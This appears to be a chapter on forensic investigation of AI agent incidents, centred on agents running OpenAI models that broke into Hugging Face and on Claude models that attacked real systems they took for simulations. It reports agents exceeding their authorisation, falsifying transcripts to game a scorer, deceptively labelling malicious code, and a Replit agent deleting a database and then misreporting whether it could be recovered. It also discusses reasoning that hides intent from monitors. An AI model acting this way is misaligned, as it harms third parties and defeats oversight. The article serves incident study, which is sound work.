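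Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that AI-assisted monitoring had first revealed the attack and that the company had called in outside forensic specialists. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company described an autonomous AI agent system that had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its own models as the source five days after the disclosure.

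OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases almost by accident. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) summarises a timeline that OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July, OpenAI found that agents had attacked its package store. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

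Two companies had independently recorded the same secret credentials, one because its agents had used them and the other because an attacker had. This match is stronger evidence of who was responsible than the account names and request tags that outsiders had found on public websites.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates Hugging Face's detailed forensic account to 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, described it the next day as just released. The account covers about 17,600 actions that the company recovered, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

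Those dates span about four and a half days, but Hugging Face writes that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The accounts agree, because the recovered actions begin before the break-in. Greenblatt and his colleagues put the first extraction of data at about 04:40 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last recovered action. The daily figures that noze gives add up to 17,613 actions, and 4,914 of them (28 percent) are from 9 and 10 July, so not all of the 17,600 actions took place inside Hugging Face.

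Activity in both records also peaked on 11 July. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from that day, about twice as many as from any other, and the agents posted most often on their board that day. Both records also date the agents' loss of access to 13 July. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access then, and in transcripts from that day agents write that their credentials have stopped working.

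Hugging Face's account is less independent than it first appears. The company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a "code sandbox", a rented computing environment. This was probably the one the agents had taken over and used as a base for the attack. If so, the agents may have had control over these logs, though OpenAI did not. Hugging Face's own server logs would be better evidence for checking a suspicious transcript.

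A full comparison would go through the attack action by action, which the METR and Redwood investigators did not attempt. They relied on the two companies for some of the technical details and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI's outside advisers may be in the best position to make this comparison. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that these advisers, who include the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's.

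### Where the accounts differ

The biggest difference is in the number of attackers. Hugging Face's forensic account describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models", while the transcripts show about 700 agents. The transcripts are much better evidence on this point, because each one records a separate run. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that shared credentials, tools and a rented computer could easily have looked like one intruder. Victims of other attacks may make the same mistake, which is a reason to treat the number of agents in an incident as unknown until somebody has seen the developer's records.

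The accounts also disagree about what the agents were after. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt and his colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face presented its view as an inference, and it was a reasonable one given the files the intruder looked for.

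A smaller disagreement concerns the credentials an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, and the METR and Redwood report mentions two that worked. Perhaps only two of the 14 worked, or perhaps the analysis agent that summarised the episode missed others that did. OpenAI writes that the agent that found the credentials confirmed that the accounts behind them could write to the platform, which makes the first explanation somewhat less likely. That agent's transcript should show how many it tested, and Hugging Face should know how many it had to cancel.

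## Using AI models to read the transcripts

The analysis agent that may have missed some of those credentials was one of many. Greenblatt and his colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, a transcript of four million tokens contains about three million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read it, but the investigators spent only six days, or 144 hours, at OpenAI.

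### Twelve sweeps

In a classifier sweep, a model reads every transcript and flags each passage that shows a specified behaviour. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. One looked for agents attacking Hugging Face and produced the figure of about 700 attackers. Others looked for agents that deceived humans, tampered with transcripts, helped one another without clear benefit to themselves, or tried to warn a human.

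The longest transcripts don't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so each sweep went through them one window at a time. For each window, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, if there were any. It explained what was happening in each entry, assigned a subcategory, rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and justified the rating.

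An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample from every subcategory. It searched some of the transcripts for context, and sometimes had a subagent read a whole transcript. It then wrote up how common and serious the behaviour was. Including the random sample was sensible, because the highest-rated entries alone would make almost any behaviour look dramatic.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, reading many board messages and parts of many transcripts, although an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts. They used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and let them use the model without its cyber classifiers, which had caused problems at first.

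With that much computing power, the constraint was human attention. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the final output of three sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

### Errors the investigators found

An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results. The investigators found them in follow-up work and then added a sweep specifically for tampering. That sweep produced the count of 96 affected transcripts, but it missed others, including one from the agent that started the message board. The wording may partly explain the first failure, since one of the early sweeps covered only deception of humans, while the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. The second failure is harder to fix because much of the falsification happened in complicated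 background processes that were hard for the classifier to interpret.

The sweep for agents that tried or considered warning humans also produced false alarms, and only three to six of its ten hits were real. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors were of judgement. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading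 about, so its summaries may be too charitable. They believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human had enough time to do the analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also partly judging its own conduct, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. In the same incident, it had worked with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds. The investigators didn't see it lie in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Anthropic had a similar problem when it used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. A partial test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts in which people have already confirmed misconduct, some of it its own and some by other models, and see whether it reports its own less often.

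These weaknesses matter much less when a person has read the passage in context. They matter most for counts and for claims that something did not happen. The disagreement with Hugging Face about motive is an example. Analysis agents classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer. They labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 percent, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So it's fairly safe to say that the scorer interested nearly all of these agents, but the 60–30 split is weak evidence of their main motives.

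### Finding the step that went wrong

The investigators did not publish sensitivity and specificity figures for their sweeps. The closest measurements come from research on failure attribution, in which a model reads the transcript of a failed run and has to name the step that caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions. The model has to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the decisive error is at:

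*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading and labelling the runs, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, so the answer key is partly a matter of judgement.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error from the origin, which is the earliest step at which the state of the run deviated in a way that led to the failure. The two can be different steps. For the lost invoices, the origin might be when the scaffold cut the line about the colleague, while the agent's decisive error was the delete command. An investigator who asks a model where a run went wrong should specify which of the two they want.

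*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the model has to give both the location and the type of each error. The benchmark has 148 runs with 841 labelled errors.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on Who&When found for 2026. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking but left out the film *Demon Slayer*, and a wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

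*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined whether such benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Part of the audit used AFTraj, a benchmark that includes some failures that agents produced on their own.

| Source | Task | Sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Exact decisive step | 184 runs from Who&When | 14.2% |
| Deshpande and colleagues, 2025 | Location and type of errors | 148 runs from TRAIL | 11% |
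| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Exact decisive step | 184 runs from Who&When | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Exact step of a planted error | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 80.3% |
| Xu and Gao, 2026 | First faulty turn | 55 natural failures from AFTraj | 54.5% |

On Who&When, the best score rose from about one in seven to about one in two in a year and a half. Most of the improvement seems to come from better methods. When Deng and colleagues gave the newer models a whole run and asked them to identify the step, the models were right only 14.7 to 17.9 percent of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that larger models were not consistently better when prompted directly.

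Models find the right step less often in longer runs. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same series as the investigators' model, judged one step at a time and found the right one in about 32 percent of the shorter Who&When runs and 19 percent of the longer ones. In *FALAT* (2026), the best configuration's accuracy fell from 46.0 to 29.1 percent. Even the longer runs are far shorter than the Hugging Face transcripts.

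The score of 80.3 percent is less impressive than it looks, because plain prompting finds about 70 percent of the failures in Who&When Pro. Researchers created those failures by adding an instruction that made an agent go wrong at a chosen step, and Xu and Gao showed that planted errors can leave traces in the wording. For the two kinds of agent in the benchmark that record their reasoning, a simple program that examined the words of one step at a time found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs. Because the program never compared steps, its success can't have come from analysing what went wrong.

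Models trained on one agent's labelled runs also scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses only prompting, so its result doesn't necessarily depend on such traces, but that result is still a poor guide to how well the method would work on real failures.

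The best scores on real failures are close to 50 percent. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 54.5 percent on the natural failures in AFTraj, about the same as DeFA on Who&When. The table has no results from the strongest models now available, which may do better.

An investigator's task can be both harder and easier than these tests. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from a run already known to have failed, whereas an investigator often has to find the bad runs first. But a sweep only has to recognise a behaviour, which may be easier than choosing the one step that decided the outcome. The analysis agents did very well when they had an exact text to look for, as when they traced the board messages.

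An answer that is a few steps off may still be good enough if a person reads the surrounding steps. DeFA came within three steps of the right answer in 69 to 72 percent of the Who&When runs, and plain prompting did so in 61 to 73 percent. For a person who reads the nearby steps anyway, the more elaborate method therefore adds little in some cases. The end of the run is a poor place to start reading, though. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 coding runs by letting the agent continue from different points, and found it at a median of 28 percent of the way through.

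### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

If investigators know how often a classifier is wrong, they can correct its counts. Suppose a sweep flags 12 percent of 1,300 transcripts (all the numbers in this example are invented). Its sensitivity, the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags, is 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone, is 95 percent. If *p* is the true prevalence, the flagged transcripts are a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

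flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3 percent

About 121 of the transcripts contain the behaviour. The sweep flagged 97 of these and 59 of the other 1,179, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

The correction becomes very fragile when the behaviour is rare. Suppose another sweep, also with a sensitivity of 80 percent, flags 2 percent of transcripts:

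| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |

If specificity is 98.5 percent instead of 99, the estimated prevalence halves. Measuring specificity that precisely requires people to read many transcripts. If they label 200 transcripts as free of the behaviour and the classifier flags two of them, the measured specificity is 99 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 96.4 to 99.9 percent. The true prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.4 percent.

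Long transcripts make false alarms more likely. A classifier that wrongly flags one window in a thousand will wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts that have 50 windows each, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Agents that ran for longer will look worse even if they behaved no differently. Investigators should therefore measure error rates on whole transcripts of similar length to those in the sweep.

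For a rare behaviour, reading every flagged passage is usually better, as the investigators did for agents that thought about warning humans. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover real cases that the sweep missed. If the sweep caught only half of the real cases, the true number would be between 6 and 12, still under 1 percent of the transcripts. The finding that agents very rarely considered warning anyone is therefore quite secure, unless the sweep missed nearly all the real cases.

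No formula can correct for an unclear definition. The investigators report that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, so both figures could be right.

### Checks on the analysis

The most useful safeguard is a sample that people label without seeing the model's answers. It should include transcripts that the classifier didn't flag, because the cases it missed will be among those. If the investigators use the sample to improve their prompt, they need a fresh sample to measure the final error rates. At least two people should label some of the same transcripts. The uncertainty among the Who&When experts suggests that labellers will sometimes disagree, and investigators can use those disagreements to tighten the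 definition. For very rare behaviours, investigators also need planted cases, as in a search for rare incidents.

Using a second model from another developer would reduce the conflict of interest, although the two models can still make the same mistakes. Even a crude second method can help. On the 163 failures in the AFTraj test set, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier were each right 82 times, but both were right on only 36, so at least one was right on 128. A human reader can't tell from a disagreement which method to believe, but does know to check that transcript. If a developer is reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, investigators could run an open-weight model on the developer's own computers.

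An analysis should give the transcript and entry for every quotation, so that a simple program can catch invented ones by checking that the words are there. Recording the source would also have prevented a smaller problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where Greenblatt and his colleagues lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they published. A genuine quotation can still mislead without its context, so a person should read the steps around any passage that supports an important claim.

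Investigators should also have a separate agent search for cases that contradict the main finding. In the Hugging Face transcripts, ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents, but one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked sandbox. Leaving out these cases would have made the agents seem more uniform than they were.

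A person has to judge the objections as well. The analysis agent that played down the malicious code did so partly because the attacker had approval on the message board, but that approval came from other agents that had no authority to give it.

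## What the agent's own words can show

Investigators could read both the reasoning of the agent that submitted the malicious code and the description it attached, but they couldn't question the model behind most of the attack. According to Greenblatt and his colleagues, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Anthropic questioned its models thousands of times about their break-ins.

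An agent's reasoning, its messages and its later explanations all come from the same model, but they are evidence of different things.

### Reasoning, messages and later explanations

An agent writes its reasoning before it acts, and the model reads that reasoning when it produces the next step, so the reasoning is good evidence of what information the model was working with. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Given this remark, it is implausible that the agent had missed the limit. The remark is convincing partly because it counts against what the agents were doing. A remark that excuses the plan, such as a claim that the target is only simulated, deserves more suspicion. If the reasoning doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that it played no part.

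Messages are written for a reader, so they mainly show what the agent wanted that reader to believe or do. On the agents' message board, an agent called KAM1196A promised to take down its own target program as an experiment, which would almost certainly make it fail its task. When it then tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A's task was already lost and that the result "saves hundreds". This message is good evidence that KAM1196A was pressured, but not that the experiment would have helped anyone. To learn how the pressure affected KAM1196A, investigators had to read its reasoning, where it had written that "continuity and fairness says go".

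Investigators also have to establish who sent a message. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

When an agent explains its actions after a run, it generates new text. To get such an explanation, researchers usually cut the transcript at a chosen point, add a question and let the model answer. This has an advantage over interviewing a person months later, because the same model reading the same text should be in roughly the state it was in during the run. But the model also reads the added question, which can change its answer.

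### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents' words changed Hugging Face's account of an attempt to steal the test's answers, because they showed that many of the agents could already get the answers.

Within an hour of the main message board's creation, an agent suggested that the test generated its hidden flags from details of each task and a default seed. Another agent later extracted a real flag and confirmed that the method worked, so the agents could calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

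The agents were probably wrong about the check. As Greenblatt and his colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and passed. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would have found it very hard to guess that they were acting on a false belief about the scorer.

The analysis agents' tags for the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 UTC on 11 July, show a wider mix of reasons. An agent could have several tags:

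| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

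The top two figures are little help in choosing between the rival accounts, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both tags (97 + 89 − 100). At most 11 agents showed an interest in the scorer but not in solutions or other runs. The records of other runs could have served either purpose, since they might contain an answer or show how the scorer had treated one. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, hoped that earlier agents' logs would contain "novel exploration" even if all those agents had failed.

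The tags have other weaknesses besides the lack of careful human checking. They record that a reason appeared in the text, not how much it mattered. The sample covers one hour, when the method of attack was already on the board, and agents that joined earlier may have had different reasons. The agents were also copies of much the same model and had been reading one another's messages on the board, so their stated reasons are not independent evidence. If the board presented the attack as a way to learn about the scorer, newcomers may simply have repeated that.

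Outsiders often can't read the exact words either. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They marked parts of some paraphrases where they weren't sure of the meaning.

One unusual reason to trust the agents' reasoning in this case is that a search found no evidence that they manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scorer, even though they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", and the agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look there.

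The revised account is probably right about what most of the agents wanted, mainly because they already had a way to produce the flags. The tags are much weaker evidence for it. "Stealing answers" was incomplete but not false, because many agents would still have welcomed a solution that looked legitimate.

### What Anthropic's models said about their targets

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have broken into real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

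The four models' statements differed. The table shows what each model wrote during its run alongside its answers to questions that researchers later inserted into the transcript.

| Model | Reasoning during the run | Answers to later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated the results of its actions as simulated in 72% of cases and as real in 1% | Acknowledged possible real-world impact in up to about 88% of answers early on, and in almost none by the time it published the malware |
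| Internal research model | While testing whether the internet was real, read 31% of the evidence as real and 38% as simulated | Mostly denied that its targets were real, until it recognised a company's name |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Called the target a real website with real users, but treated it as part of the exercise | Real company: 89% yes. Authorised to access it: 75% yes |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Described the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of reasoning blocks, and as possibly a third party's in 1% | Built for the exercise: 79%. Real system taking part: 21%. Unrelated third party: 0% |

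Mythos 5 nearly recognized early on that it was using the real internet. It noticed that PyPI's registration page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and would not be okay. Then it decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

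To test whether the model could have judged the results better, Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results likely signs of a real system. Anthropic takes the gap between 79 percent and 1 percent as evidence of biased reasoning, and some of it surely is. But the comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The original agent had been told that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, and the copies lacked that context. The copies also had to say whether each result suggested a real system, while the agent didn't address the question in 27 percent of cases.

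The internal research model took more care, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was on a sealed replica. Separate copies read 66 percent of the same evidence as real, against 31 percent in the original run, a much smaller gap than for Mythos 5. Anthropic points out that the figures for the two models cover different things, since those for the internal model come only from the period when it was actively debating the question.

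The early Opus 4.6 had broken its target machine by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. It never described its surroundings as a simulation. In 1 percent of its reasoning blocks, all around the same point in the run, it considered that the machines might belong to someone unrelated, and at one step it wrote that they could be random cloud machines.

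None of that doubt appears in its later answers. When researchers asked what it was interacting with, it chose "built for the exercise" 79 percent of the time and a real third party arranged by the organisers 21 percent of the time. It never chose an unrelated third party, and it always said that it had authorisation. These answers don't strictly contradict the earlier reasoning, because a model can suspect something without thinking it the most likely explanation. But an investigator with only the answers would have concluded that the agent never considered an unrelated third party, when its reasoning shows that it did and carried on anyway.

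Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to abort eight times, but it calls this assessment preliminary. Its reasoning seems sound, because those attempts are better evidence of reluctance than anything the model said about itself.

### What later questioning can establish

An agent's later statements are most useful when somebody can check them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It said it had panicked and that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

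The false statement about recovery doesn't prove that the agent was lying, since it may never have checked whether a rollback was possible. Either way, Lemkin would have lost the data needlessly if he had believed the statement. The claim about panic is harder to assess because there was nothing comparable to test it against. It sounds like a confession, but a person might write the same thing after such a mistake, and models learn from a great deal of human writing.

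Anthropic mostly asked the models about their beliefs, and the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Opus 4.7 usually said that it was authorised to access the real company's system, and in one exchange it put the probability at 95 percent. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every sample that its actions were not permitted.

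This shows that Opus 4.7 could infer from information it already had that it lacked permission. It doesn't show that the model made this inference during the attack, because the second question nearly states the objection. The finding could still help with a fix, since a model that can answer the question correctly might behave better if it were prompted to consider it before acting.

The internal research model's confession is a clearer case of the same problem. Researchers told the model that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence against one, then asked whether that was biased. It conceded at least part of the bias in every answer and all of it in 60 percent. These figures would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also made the same accusation about sound reasoning and counted how often the model confessed.

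Another of Anthropic's results suggests that such admissions need not involve any memory of the run. The company gave three of the incident transcripts to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had taken no part in the incidents. Both admitted bias at or near 100 percent of the time. They can only have been judging the transcripts, and a model that did take part may be doing the same when it admits bias.

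Mythos 5's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the facts. When researchers described its reply as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. When the scaffold shortened the model's history for the second time, the share rose from almost nothing to about 40 percent, although this did not change whether the internet was real.

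Contradictions can be informative even when no single answer is reliable. When Mythos 5 said there was some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took this back and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 percent. SC Media's summary gives the 56 percent without mentioning that the model had first acknowledged some risk, so readers can't see that it contradicted itself. As Anthropic points out, two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of the model's beliefs. But we can't tell from the contradiction which answer to discard, or whether the model had a settled belief at all.

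Questioning a model after the event can show what it is able to recognise and whether its account stays consistent when challenged, but it is poor evidence of what the model believed when it acted. Repeating a question hundreds of times doesn't fix this, because it only measures more precisely how the model answers that question.

### Does the reasoning reflect what drives behaviour?

Reasoning written before an act avoids some of these problems, but it may still leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about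 39 percent.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more encouraging result the same year in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, and the monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalized the agent during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing the intention.

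The two results are compatible. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it is much harder to plan a long attack without putting some of the plan into words. The agents at Hugging Face worked for days, so their reasoning was probably more informative than a short answer to a multiple-choice question. According to Greenblatt and his colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which should have given the agents less reason to disguise them.

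Those experiments used older models. More recently, Anthropic measured how far the reasoning of Mythos 5 had misled its monitor. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions when it was shown the reasoning, and about 50 percent when it wasn't.

The monitor had the opposite result on the internal research model's transcript. It flagged the incident, but probably only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, which wasn't obvious from the actions alone. It therefore makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the transcripts where the results differ.

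Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain language. Of 234 actions where the model's text referred to a simulation, 44 (19 percent) had descriptions indicating that the environment was real. This might mean that the model's internal activity contained information that its text left out. But the tool can produce false descriptions, just as an agent can write false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

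The problem may be growing, as OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, one of its newest models. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing or about to do. When monitorability is lower, a transcript with no suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Using the words as hypotheses

The agent's reasoning is useful despite these limits. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A list of commands is usually compatible with many motives, but an explanation can be specific enough to test, even if it is misleading.

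Opus 4.7 described its target as real but part of the exercise. If that was why it attacked, more proof that the company was real should make no difference, but a notice forbidding access should stop it. Mythos 5 said that its surroundings were simulated, so evidence of a real internet should have stopped it. Anthropic could test both predictions by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue.

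## Rerunning the situation to test an explanation

Anthropic ran both tests. For Mythos 5, the company went back to the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the malicious package, added signs that the system was real, such as certificate details, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 percent of reruns without the added signs and in 88 percent with them, but the share of reruns in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent.

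The researchers then added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line included, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In these counterfactual reruns, researchers run the agent again from the same point with one feature of the situation changed. The results count against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked simply because it believed it was in a simulation. If that belief had been decisive, the model should have become at least somewhat more careful as its doubts grew. The results fit better with a model that carries on unless it is certain of doing harm. The last edit is hard to interpret, though, because servers don't normally display a statement that they are not emulations. The model may have read the line as a message from the organisers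 about what was allowed.

Opus 4.7 behaved more as its reasoning would suggest. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked significantly less often.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Reruns like these are a central technique in model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a bad action as misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

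The distinction matters because the two cases need different fixes. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape the monitoring, it would probably look for a way around the filter.

The deletion fits either motive, and perhaps others an investigator wouldn't think of. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Although this looked like deception, Anthropic's follow-up found that the model had taken the planted material for an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

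The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. The list is a good reason to investigate before accusing a model, but it doesn't show how often the benign explanation is right. Five of the ten come from the post's researchers or from Anthropic's study of its own models. One of the explanations also isn't very benign. The post attributes Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive methods to an excessive drive to finish the user's task. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic describes the same model's recklessness as a form of misalignment and a milder version of what it found in Mythos 5.

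The two categories also don't cover every case. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it believed was real. There is little evidence that it knew it was violating anyone's intent, but "mistake" seems too generous because the model almost never questioned whether it had permission.

### Turning an incident into an experiment

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, describes six environments that researchers built for practice, in which models behave in worrying ways. The researchers read the chain of thought to find possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they rely on separate experiments that point to the same conclusion.

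The firm that lost its invoices could do this too. It would first use its saved records to rerun the agent many times without changing anything. This gives the base rate, which is how often the agent deletes the folder in the original situation.

Anthropic's internal research model decided to stop its attack, but when Anthropic reran it, the model kept attacking in most of the runs. The decision to stop may therefore have been luck, though without the base rate it would look like good evidence of restraint.

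Next, the firm would list the rival explanations and work out what each predicts. If the agent deleted the folder because the scaffold had cut the line about the colleague, restoring the line should make deletions rarer. If the model took "old" to mean "disposable", renaming the folder should do the same. The firm would test each change separately and compare the new deletion rate with the base rate.

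An explanation that passes should then predict what happens in a new situation, such as a folder of contracts on another server. Otherwise, it may fit only the case it was based on.

Edits can easily change more than the investigator intended. Deleting a sentence from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so it helps to run another version that replaces the sentence with a neutral one of the same length. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a similarly controlled test in a simulated mailbox, where the model has the same goal, messages and tools in every version. One version includes a note that names the harmful action. Another removes the note but still opens the same messages for the model, so any difference between the two should come from the note.

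Researchers usually have another model judge whether each rerun shows the behaviour, and that model can also make mistakes. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, since a judge that is too strict will be too strict in both. Those comparisons are reliable only if the judge makes similar errors in each condition. In a check of 30 mailbox runs, the labels agreed on 9 of 10 runs with the note but only 6 of 10 without it. Unequal errors like these could create a false difference between conditions or hide a real one.

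### How many reruns are enough

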